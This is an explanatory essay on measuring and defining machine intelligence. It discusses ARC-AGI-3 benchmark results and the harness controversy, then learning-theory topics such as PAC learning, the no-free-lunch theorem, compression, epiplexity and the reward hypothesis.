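The scores at release were extremely low. A system that finished only the introductory level of every five-level game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That figure presumably comes from the run that scored 99.9%, since beating people on so many levels would give a score far above 62.7%. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement published by OpenAI.

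The human baseline is fairly demanding because it excludes people who gave up on a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. Those games are easier than the semi-private ones, so if the estimate is right, even 62.7% is probably higher than the average tester would score.

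### Where the system ends

Astra's two scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that passes a model each screen, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's internal reasoning available from one move to the next and condenses a long history so that the model can keep using it.

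OpenAI had found how much this matters while investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July. After each move, the official software discarded the model's private reasoning. It kept the past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old material instead of cutting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

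Memory seems to have mattered more for Astra than the amount of reasoning before each move. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. Its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort was 34 points lower.

Whether to credit Astra with the higher score depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose the table-clearing robot has a memory card, and a tester removes the card after every plate. The robot will do badly, and its designer can fairly object that she built it to work with the card. But the tester may be comparing ten robots and want them all to work under the same conditions. Both scores are accurate, but one measures the robot with its card and the other measures it without.

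A harness can also contain knowledge of the games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed using three of the public games. On another game it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The researchers had built in strategies that suited some games and not others. If the harness counts as part of the system, its strategies must count as priors in Chollet's formula. Keeping a record of the model's own reasoning adds no such strategies, so it is a much weaker reason to discount a score.

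The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet drew a similar line in response to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to all customers, provided testers reported the settings and the cost. He conceded that using different settings for different companies' models created "a potential parity issue". By this standard, the 99.9% is a legitimate result for Astra together with OpenAI's memory software. The 62.7% figure is better for a comparison with Opus 5, because ARC Prize tested both models with its own software.

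### Practice on similar games

ARC Prize designed the new test to resist the kind of training that it suspects helped models on the old ones. The test has 110 hidden games and only 25 public ones, and the hidden games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. The foundation doesn't report public scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a real example of a table of stored answers, a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

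These precautions work against copying particular games, but they can't stop a company from training a model on a million invented games of the same general kind. Opus 5 came under suspicion of this in July. ARC Prize credited its record score to stronger logical reasoning and noted that the model had turned some games into algebra. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and reported results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

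Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data for that genre of game. One private test can't establish what data Anthropic used, and a model that reasons better might also improve unevenly. But the suspicion points to a gap between the definition and the test, because the score counts only the actions a system takes after it first encounters a game, not its earlier training. A model that has never seen such a game gets the same score as one that has played a million, if both take the same number of actions. Chollet's formula would rate the first model higher, because it began with less of the solution. Companies rarely disclose their training data in enough detail for a tester to correct for this.

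Even so, practice on invented games wouldn't make the score worthless. A system that practised on a million of them and then mastered hidden games with new mechanics would have generalised to some extent, though the score alone can't show how far.

### Counting actions and not computation

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper combines data, time, computing and risk into a single count of actions, which it calls an "opinionated decision". Counting actions penalises blind trial and error. It also allows a direct comparison between people and machines, even though their computing is hard to measure in the same units. The measure suits a robot working near a wine glass too, since every movement there carries some risk.

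However, the rule does not count the calculation done between moves, so, as Banwait notes, it favours systems that calculate a great deal before each one. Astra's run in the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, and the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, or roughly $13 to $21 a game. Astra therefore matched people in actions at many times the price. Wang would also object that a game that waits indefinitely for the next move never requires a system to work with too little time.

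ARC Prize responds by plotting cost alongside score on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which describes solving problems with minimal resources as part of intelligence. Reasoning more per move can lower the total cost. In the Standard harness, Astra scored only 38.6% at medium effort but cost $48,090, because it took more moves and each one required another call to the model.

The foundation's separate competition limits computing directly. Entrants get nine hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet connection, for a hidden set of games. Banwait reports that a system built around a freely available model scored 16.53 under these conditions, compared with 1.21 for the first milestone winner. The competition is closer to Wang's kind of test than the main leaderboard is, because commercial models on the leaderboard can use far more computing.

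Banwait also argues that the number of actions reflects both how well a model perceives the grid and how fast it learns. On the opening level of ls20, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it received the screen as 4,096 numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when given a picture of the same screen, and in 6 when given a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, however, says that perception is not what limits the leading models, because Opus 4.6 could win some games through the usual interface once it had a suitable harness.

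Neither piece of evidence is strong. Banwait ran each condition once on one level, and the harness in the foundation's example let the model run code to examine past screens, which may have helped it perceive them. If perception does matter, a low score might mean either that a system learns slowly or that it reads grids badly. A person would presumably also take more actions if they had to play from a printed list of 4,096 numbers.

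### Whether efficiency on puzzles is enough

A more basic objection is that fast learning is only part of what people mean by intelligence. Suppose one engineer quickly becomes competent at anything she tries but never gets further, while another takes ten years to master a single field and then solves a problem no one else could. If the threshold θ is ordinary competence, Chollet's formula ranks the quick learner higher. If θ is the level needed to solve the hard problem, the quick learner scores zero, because no training would bring her to that level. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of θ, which efficiency doesn't determine. Like Schank's definition, Chollet's formula also gives no credit to an expert who can no longer learn.

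Accepting efficiency as the definition leaves open whether one class of puzzles can represent all the skills a system might acquire. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the ARC-AGI-3 games isolate the novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation that real tasks also involve. ARC Prize deliberately kept language and cultural knowledge out of the games so that a model couldn't rely on what it had read. But most skills people want from a machine use such knowledge, and part of learning them efficiently is recognising which old knowledge applies. The games also leave out deadlines, other people and handling physical objects.

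Some evidence supports the tests' wider relevance. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that ARC-AGI-1 identified the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, when other tests didn't, and that these models later proved useful for programming. The evidence from Astra is less favourable. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 at launch on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, while its ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness was eight times higher. The index measures existing skill more than learning, and the firm soon replaced it with a harder version. Still, if the games captured a general ability to learn, one might expect such a large improvement to show up elsewhere.

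ARC Prize makes a fairly modest claim for the test. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers said that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. The foundation says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it expects to need new tests as that gap changes. The series therefore has a moving boundary, like Rich and Knight's definition of AI. When machines match people on one set of puzzles, the designers look for another on which people still learn faster, so a low score on each new test partly reflects how the designers chose the puzzles.

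## Specifying what is to be learned from data

Even with an exact definition of intelligence, the designer of a learning system still has to decide what kind of thing the system should learn, how the system will represent it, and which errors training will penalise. The definition alone doesn't specify what the learning algorithm should change after each example.

The simplest thing to learn is a function, a rule that gives one output for each input. The table-clearing robot might learn a function from a picture of a plate to "finished" or "not finished". It could instead learn a probability distribution, such as a 70% chance that the diner has finished. It could also learn a way of learning, which takes a few examples from a new restaurant and produces a rule for that restaurant. In that case each restaurant counts as one example, so a robot that has practised on 500 tables in one restaurant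 has 500 examples for learning about plates but only one for learning how to adapt to restaurants.

### A program that learns draughts

Mitchell's (1997) lecture slides for his textbook illustrate these choices with draughts. The program could learn a function from a board to a move, or it could learn a function V from a board to a number and choose the move that leads to the board with the highest number.

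Mitchell defines V exactly. A final board is worth 100 if the program has won, −100 if it has lost and 0 for a draw. Any other board has the value of the best final board the program can reach from it with optimal play until the end. This definition gives correct values, but Mitchell says it "is not operational". Calculating V means searching the whole tree of possible continuations, according to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin. With 8 legal moves at each turn and 40 turns left, there would be 8⁴⁰, or about 10³⁶, continuations.

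The intended target is therefore V, but the program learns an approximation, V̂, which adds up six counts:

V̂ = w₀ + w₁ × black pieces + w₂ × red pieces + w₃ × black kings + w₄ × red kings + w₅ × red pieces under threat + w₆ × black pieces under threat.

Training adjusts the seven weights. Nobody can supply the true value of a board in the middle of a game, so the program uses its own estimate for a later board as the training value. The values of final boards are known, and repeated training carries them back to earlier positions, so the program does not learn only from its own estimates.

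Suppose black has 6 pieces, including one king, and red has 5 pieces and no kings. Black threatens one piece and red threatens two. With weights of 0, 2, −2, 5, −5, 1 and −1, the board's value is 12 − 10 + 5 + 1 − 2 = 6. If the later board's value is 10, the error is 4. The program changes each weight by the error times the corresponding count times a small constant, which the designer also has to choose. With a constant of 0.01, the weight on black pieces rises by 4 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.24, and after all the changes the estimate is 8.72, closer to 10. With a constant of 0.1, the estimate would be 33.2.

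This program cannot learn to distinguish two boards with the same six counts, even if one is winning and the other is lost. A neural network that takes the whole board as input could. But according to the Texas slides, a more expressive representation needs more examples, because more functions fit the same data.

### Which errors to penalise

Mitchell's rule reduces the squared error, so an error of 4 counts sixteen times as much as an error of 1. With a different penalty, a system would learn something different from the same data. Suppose diners have finished 70% of the plates that look a certain way. If training penalises every wrong answer equally, the best answer for such a plate is always "finished". If the system reports a probability and training penalises the squared error, the best answer is 0.7.

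A probability is more useful to the robot than a yes-or-no answer because some mistakes may be worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 5 for taking an unfinished meal and 1 for leaving a finished plate. If a plate has a 70% chance of being finished, taking it has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, while leaving it has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The robot should take a plate only if the probability that it is finished is above five sixths. If the owner later changes the penalties, the robot can use the same probabilities with a new threshold, whereas a robot that had learned only yes-or-no answers might need retraining.

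### Valiant's criterion

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a criterion for successful learning from examples in *A Theory of the Learnable*. A learner is *probably approximately correct* if, given enough examples, it will probably produce a rule that is approximately right. In symbols,

Pr[error(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here h is the rule the learner produces, and error(h) is the chance that h is wrong about a new case. The designer chooses ε, the error she can tolerate, and δ, the risk she accepts of drawing an unlucky set of examples. The learner must meet the criterion for any ε and δ above zero and any distribution of cases. The number of examples and the computing time it needs must not grow too fast as ε and δ shrink.

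Suppose the true rule is one of 1,000 candidates and the learner picks any candidate that fits all its examples. A candidate that is wrong more than 5% of the time has at most a 0.95ᵐ chance of fitting m examples. The chance that any of the bad candidates fits them all is at most 1,000 × 0.95ᵐ. With 225 examples this falls below 1%, which meets the criterion for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. With a million candidates, the learner would need only 360 examples.

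But the designer has to restrict the candidates. If the input is 20 yes-or-no facts and she allows every possible function of them, the same calculation requires about 14 million examples, although there are only about a million different inputs.

The guarantee also assumes that training examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Mitchell's draughts program can violate this assumption, because it trains by playing against itself but is measured by the share of games it wins in a world tournament. A champion may steer the game into positions that never came up in practice. The guarantee also doesn't cover a robot that is trained at lunchtime and used in the evening, however many lunches it trains on. Even if the distribution stays the same, the criterion limits only the average error, so a robot with an error rate of 5% might make all its mistakes at tables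 with children.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose there is no restriction on the candidates, and the robot judges whether a diner has finished from three yes-or-no facts: whether the plate is empty, whether the cutlery is lying together, and whether the seat is empty. The robot has seen five of the eight possible combinations and knows the right answer for each of those five.

Three combinations remain, and each could have either answer, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions still fit everything the robot has seen. Whatever it guesses, it gets all three right under one of these functions, two right under three of them, one right under another three, and none right under the last. Averaged over the eight functions, it gets (3 + 6 + 3 + 0) ÷ 8 = 1.5 of the 3 right, the same as by tossing a coin. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a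 similar case about whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty.

The general theorem extends this reasoning to all learning algorithms. Wolpert (1996) illustrated it in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* with cross-validation, in which engineers hold back some examples, try several learning methods on the rest, and choose the one that does best on the held-back examples. "Anti-cross-validation" chooses the one that does worst. If all functions count equally, cross-validation and anti-cross-validation do equally well on unseen cases.

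Counting all functions equally is a strong assumption, because it makes the answer for each unseen combination a fair coin toss, independent of the answers for the others. Five million examples would then be no more informative about a new case than five. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore interpret equal weighting as an assumption that learning is impossible. Wolpert defended the equal weights by arguing that changing them could favour any algorithm as easily as its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he needs to justify his own weights before asking others to justify theirs. They seem right, since the mathematics alone doesn't favour any weighting.

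A weaker result holds without the equal weights. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a version for a learner that has seen examples of at most half the possible inputs. There is some task for which a perfect rule exists, but the learner has at least a 10% chance of producing a rule with an error of 10% or more.

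The theorem also depends on how the designer measures error. Wolpert counts only unseen cases, whereas most learning theory counts all future cases, including repeats of training cases. If the five familiar combinations make up 95% of the restaurant's tables, a robot that memorises them and guesses the rest is wrong only 2.5% of the time. The penalty for errors matters too, and Wolpert (1995) notes that algorithms do differ under squared error, even without assumptions about the target. A robot that answers 0.5 for every unseen combination has learned nothing about those combinations, but its average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a robot that answers 0 or 1, if all functions count equally.

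### What "general" can mean for a learner

Real problems don't seem to be spread evenly over all functions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real problems are much simpler than randomly chosen ones. If somebody labels pictures by tossing coins, the list of labels almost never has a description much shorter than the list itself. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and in most cases the result was far shorter than the original list, even counting the bits needed to describe the network.

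They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays and ad clicks into images, and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still generalised, although neighbouring pixels in these images had no spatial relationship. GPT-3, an early large language model, was much more likely to generate number sequences with short descriptions, and its larger and better versions had an even stronger preference. Language models with random weights also favoured simple sequences, so at least part of the preference comes from the design rather than training.

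A preference for simplicity can replace a limit on the number of candidates. Goldblum and colleagues give a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for a rule whose shortest program is K bits long, after n examples:

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √[(K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n].

With 100,000 examples and a 1% chance that the bound fails, a 1,000-bit rule can do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases than in training. For a 10,000-bit rule, the margin is about 19 points. The bound holds even with infinitely many candidate rules, but it is useful only if a fairly short rule fits the data.

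A "general" learner, then, is one whose preferences suit a wide range of the problems it will actually meet. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a mathematical version of this idea, in which a learner's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the real distribution of functions. The evidence from compression supports a broad preference for simplicity. That evidence is stronger for the problems people bring to machine learning than for the world as a whole, because researchers tend to collect and publish datasets in which they expect to find a pattern.

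Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest a more modest kind of generality. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, here a set of candidate rules that the designer chooses for the job. The algorithm can be general because it does as well as possible with whatever model it receives. The designer has to defend the model's assumption about the world only for that job.

In the restaurant example, she might assume that the right answer depends on at most one of the three facts. Suppose that, in the five cases seen, the diner had finished whenever the plate was empty and not otherwise. Then "finished if the plate is empty" is the only candidate left. The cutlery, for example, matches the plate in only four of the eight combinations, so it can't explain all five answers. The robot now gets all three unseen combinations right if the assumption is true, but might get all three wrong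 if it is false. The five examples are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the model.

### Prediction as a general target

Choosing a separate function for every job is a lot of work, and some researchers think a single target, predicting what comes next, could cover most jobs. A system predicting the next few seconds of a restaurant video would benefit from knowing about dishes, gravity and diners' habits. The designer wouldn't have to label anything, because the rest of the video supplies the right answers.

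Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in 1964. It considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far and, like AIXI, gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the sequence is 01010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program alternates forever, while a 20-bit program alternates for eight digits and then prints only 1s. The shorter one has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so the predictor gives the next digit a 99.9% chance of being 0. If the next digit is 1, the predictor discards the shorter program and uses the longer one.

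If a computable rule with a complexity of K bits generates a binary sequence, the predictor's squared errors in estimating the rule's probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence is. For a 1,000-bit rule, the squared error averages at most about 0.00035 per digit over a million digits. This bound holds for every computable rule, but the predictor itself is uncomputable, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity is.

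#### Prediction and compression

A good predictor is also a good compressor. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses about log₂(1/p) bits to record an event with predicted probability p. If a language model gives the next word a probability of 1/2, recording it takes about 1 bit, compared with about 4 bits at a probability of 1/16. Someone with the same model can reverse the process and recover the text exactly. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that the overhead for a whole dataset is no more than 2 bits, so training a model to give the actual text a higher probability is the same as training it to produce a shorter file.

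This leaves out the size of the model. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which is far too much for compressing a single book but might be worthwhile for a large enough library. Counting the model's size also prevents cheating, because if a model stored the text, that text would count toward its size.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace Turing's test with text compression. At the time, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while estimates based on people guessing the next character were about 1 bit. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well would have to know which replies were likely at each point, so it could also generate likely replies. Compression gives a numerical score, whereas Turing's test gives only a pass or fail. The paper also reports the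 criticism that a powerful compressor might not be easy to turn into a general-purpose AI.

Experiments on language models give compression some support. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues compared about 30 publicly available models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recently collected text. Average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of around −0.95 in each area.

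This close relationship doesn't show that better compression causes the higher scores, since larger models trained on more data tend to improve at both. Huang and colleagues also studied only base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants, so the result is weak evidence of how well a system will act. An average over text can also hide important errors. In a 10,000-character proof that takes 1 bit per character, predicting the decisive step badly might add 5 bits, or 0.05% of the total.

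### What a limited learner can extract

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited time, so it makes no distinction between a pattern that is easy to find and one that would take longer than the age of the universe. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make time part of the measure. They allow only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

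length of P + average number of bits needed to record the data using P.

The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure a learner with this time limit can extract. The remaining bits are its *time-bounded entropy*, which the learner can only treat as random.

Suppose a secure random-number generator turns a secret 128-bit key into a million digits of 0 and 1. In classical information theory, the digits contain only 128 bits of information. Solomonoff's predictor would in effect find the key and predict the remaining digits. But if such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, no program with a practical time limit can predict them noticeably better than by guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such a program, the digits contain almost a million bits of randomness and almost no structure.

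In practice, epiplexity is estimated by training a neural network. A simple method is to add up, throughout training, how far the prediction loss is above its final level. The invented figures below show the average loss, in bits per character, for each of four successive blocks of 1,000 characters.

| Data | Loss in each block | Final loss | Estimated structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 bits |
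| One phrase repeated | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1,000 bits |
| Restaurant reports | 7, 5, 4, 4 | 4 | 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000 bits |

The repeated phrase has the lowest final loss, but the network learns most from the reports. A designer who judged data only by final loss would choose the phrase. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method relies on a heuristic to separate structure from noise. They also use a more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data generated by another. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

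Limited time also helps explain how a system can learn from data that came from a simple rule. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play board games better than any human by playing against itself, given only the rules. An observer with unlimited time would gain almost nothing from those games, because it could calculate perfect play from the rules. In the Game of Life, an observer with enough time can apply the rules to every cell. A limited learner may do better to learn about gliders and other moving patterns, and can end up with a longer program than the one that generated the data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to a simulated financial crisis. A risk model can learn a great deal from the crisis if it is given only the simulated prices, but there may be little left to learn if it is also given the simulator's code.

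The order of the data can also matter. In classical information theory, a text contains the same total information whether it is read forwards or backwards, but language models learn English better forwards. Finzi and colleagues report that some orderings raise a network's training loss but lead it to acquire more structure and do better on unfamiliar tasks. If this holds widely, a lower prediction loss does not always mean that a system has learned more from its data.

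Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure in data is useful for a particular job. A million recorded chess games might have higher epiplexity than a thousand videos of waiters and still be worse training data for a robot that has to carry glasses.

### A good predictor that does nothing

Suppose a camera on a restaurant wall predicts nine out of ten falling glasses several seconds in advance, but isn't connected to anything, so as many glasses break as before. A robot on the floor predicts only six out of ten, but moves those six to safety. If intelligence is accurate prediction, the camera is more intelligent than the robot.

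Chen rejects defining intelligence as pure prediction because most people don't call a weather-forecasting system intelligent, however accurate it is. Such a definition also can't explain why, if two people both foresee rain but only one takes an umbrella, that person acted more intelligently. Legg and Hutter similarly criticized tests in which the test-taker's actions don't affect what happens next, writing that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

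Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit has to result from the prediction, which excludes luck. Chen divides prediction into a slow kind, which simulates possible futures and revises them as new information arrives, and a fast kind, which recognises a pattern, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. Chen thinks current AI is capable mostly of the fast kind. That description fits a program that labels photographs better than one that reasons at length before each move in an unfamiliar game.

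The ability to benefit, which Chen calls *gainability*, also has two parts: thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. The robot does both, at least for glasses, while the camera does neither. But Chen doesn't say how to weigh accuracy against gainability, so the definition can't rank this robot against a second one that predicts eight falls and prevents five.

It also needs care with people who can't act. A paralysed meteorologist may foresee a flood and know what everyone should do, yet be unable to escape. Chen could adopt Block's solution and count the capacity to benefit, by asking what the meteorologist would choose if she could act. The camera would still fail because it has no way of choosing.

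Some supporters of predictive definitions leave out benefit because it depends on the observer's opinion. In Chen's example, an animal that licks its wound looks intelligent to someone who thinks licking helps it heal, but not to someone who thinks it causes infection. Chen replies that the everyday concept of intelligence already includes subjective elements such as beliefs and desires. This reply defends the definition's similarity to ordinary usage, but including benefit makes the definition somewhat less exact, since two evaluators can agree on every prediction and action but disagree about the benefit. Better evidence about infection could settle the disagreement about the wound, but not one about what is worth having.

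The two halves of Chen's definition also need different training signals. The restaurant's recordings are enough to train prediction, because the next few seconds of video show whether a glass fell. The recordings don't show how much the owner minds a broken glass compared with an interrupted meal, so she would have to supply that judgement separately.

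## Specifying what is to be learned through reward

Reward is the usual way to supply the owner's judgement. If she deducts 5 points for a broken glass and 8 for an interrupted meal, the robot's training reflects how much she minds each. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives (quoted by Taha in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). Researchers call this the *reward hypothesis*. Universal intelligence relies on a similar assumption, since it scores every agent by reward.

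### Whether maximising reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind later made the bolder proposal that perception, language, planning and the other abilities associated with intelligence all serve to maximise reward (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). Their argument has four steps.

1. In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to earn as much reward as possible.
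2. An agent that does maximise its reward there must therefore have those abilities, even though nobody rewarded them separately.
3. Many different rewards would call for much the same abilities, so the choice of reward matters less than one might expect.
4. An agent that is good at learning from trial and error could acquire the abilities this way, and might end up with general intelligence.

Their most striking example is an agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. It has to recognise pebbles and pick them up. It could collect more by understanding tides, persuading people to join in, and eventually setting up a company to quarry and shape new pebbles.

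The best evidence Silver and colleagues give comes from AlphaZero. Researchers had long treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, and had trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and learned all of these skills together. This shows that a single reward can produce several well-integrated abilities in a game with fixed rules. Silver and colleagues concede that the environments in such examples are much narrower than those animals face.

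TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says its supporters mostly show that known abilities are consistent with it. Silver and colleagues do exclude one trivial version. A designer can always write a reward for a particular behaviour, such as producing grammatical sentences, so they claim only that abilities will arise without rewards designed for them. Even so, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim. Lecture slides from McGill University present it as a thought experiment, which seems fair.

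The environment may also explain most of an agent's abilities. If the pebble collector lives in a room with a machine that dispenses a round pebble at the press of a button, it needs only to press the button. The reward is the same as on the beach, so the difference between pressing a button and founding a company comes entirely from the surroundings. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent's surroundings shape which abilities it develops, but that they were asking which objective could give rise to all forms of intelligence. They compare this to children, who grow up differently in different cultures but become intelligent in all of them. The reply would be stronger with an independent measure of how rich an environment is, because without one a defender can blame any failure on an environment that wasn't rich enough.

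An objective can also be "enough" in principle but hopeless for training. Suppose a robot gets a reward only after 30 correct choices in a row, with two options each time. Choosing at random, it would succeed once in 2³⁰, or roughly a billion, attempts. At one attempt a minute, its first reward would take about 2,000 years on average, and it would have nothing to learn from until then.

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They point out that the agent can also learn by predicting its observations and watching other agents. Some knowledge has to come before any experience, as when a newborn gazelle runs from a lion. These additions may well make training feasible, but they also narrow the claim, because reward would be enough to state the aim while much of what the agent knows would come from other sources.

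They still think reward has to define the goal, because prediction alone gives no principle for choosing actions, as with the camera that predicted falling glasses but did nothing. Imitation does produce actions, but these may not go beyond what people already do. For example, many recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

Glukhov (2022) denies in *Reward is not enough* that reward maximisation explains knowledge, perception, language and other abilities. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the view of language as a way to gain reward goes back to behaviourism, but answer that their agents, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, can build and use internal states. Those states could help explain how an ability works, but reward alone doesn't. For example, an engineer who knows that squirrels remember where they buried nuts because it keeps them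 fed still doesn't know how to build a memory.

### Which preferences one number can express

People usually want several things at once. Bowling, Martin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Silver and colleagues reply that a single number can represent a weighted combination of aims, and that methods that keep the aims separate solve special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this preference for a single number.

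A weighted combination works if the owner has a rate of exchange, such as one broken glass for five cleared plates. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that reward cannot express two kinds of goal that lack such a rate. Some values may be incomparable, meaning that a person neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. Others may be incommensurable, for instance if no number of cleared plates could make up for an injured diner.

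*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. It proves that five conditions on these preferences are necessary and sufficient for reward to express the goal.

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
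- *Independence*: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

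The first four conditions are the standard ones from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that a number, called utility, can represent how good each history is. A designer can then define the reward for a step as the change in utility. If the evening so far is worth 7 and the next step brings it to 9, the reward is 2. But that reward may depend on everything that happened earlier in the evening. The fifth condition makes it possible to use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest observation and action. The utility of a step t followed by a history h is then

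u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

So the reward hypothesis holds only for goals that meet the conditions. Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that having a goal is different from pursuing it consistently. The theorem therefore still holds, but a designer who asks an owner what she wants may still get inconsistent answers.

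Some reasonable goals also fail. Suppose the owner wants the robot to clear as many items as possible while breaking no more than one a night on average.

| Plan | Items cleared | Average breakages | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60 | 1 | Yes |
| Fast | 100 | 2 | No |
| Cautious | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin toss between steady and cautious | 40 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between fast and cautious | 60 | 1 | Yes |

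She prefers the steady plan to the fast one, but prefers the toss that includes the fast plan to the toss that includes the steady one. This breaks independence. If each plan had a single value, half the cautious plan's value would count toward both tosses, so she would have to rank the tosses in the same order as the steady and fast plans. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show why limits on averages are a problem for reward.

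The owner's preference makes sense if her insurer checks only the average, but she then needs to state the limit separately from the reward. Otherwise, one could say that she should change her mind, since half the time the toss gives her the plan she had ruled out.

### The same choice at two tables

A much simpler task breaks the fifth condition. The robot clears one table and then another, and at each it puts the cutlery into its left or right bin. The owner doesn't mind which bin it uses, as long as it uses the same one both times. The designer can choose any reward for each bin at each table. If L₁ is the reward for using the left bin at the first table, and so on, the four policies earn these totals.

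| First table | Second table | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | L₁ + L₂ |
| Right | Right | Yes | R₁ + R₂ |
| Left | Right | No | L₁ + R₂ |
| Right | Left | No | R₁ + L₂ |

The two acceptable policies together earn L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of the four rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones, because the acceptable pair would then have a higher total. For example, a reward of 1 for each use of the left bin gives the policies 2, 0, 1 and 1, so always using the right bin scores lower than either unacceptable policy. Discounting the second reward doesn't help, because it multiplies L₂ and R₂ by the same factor.

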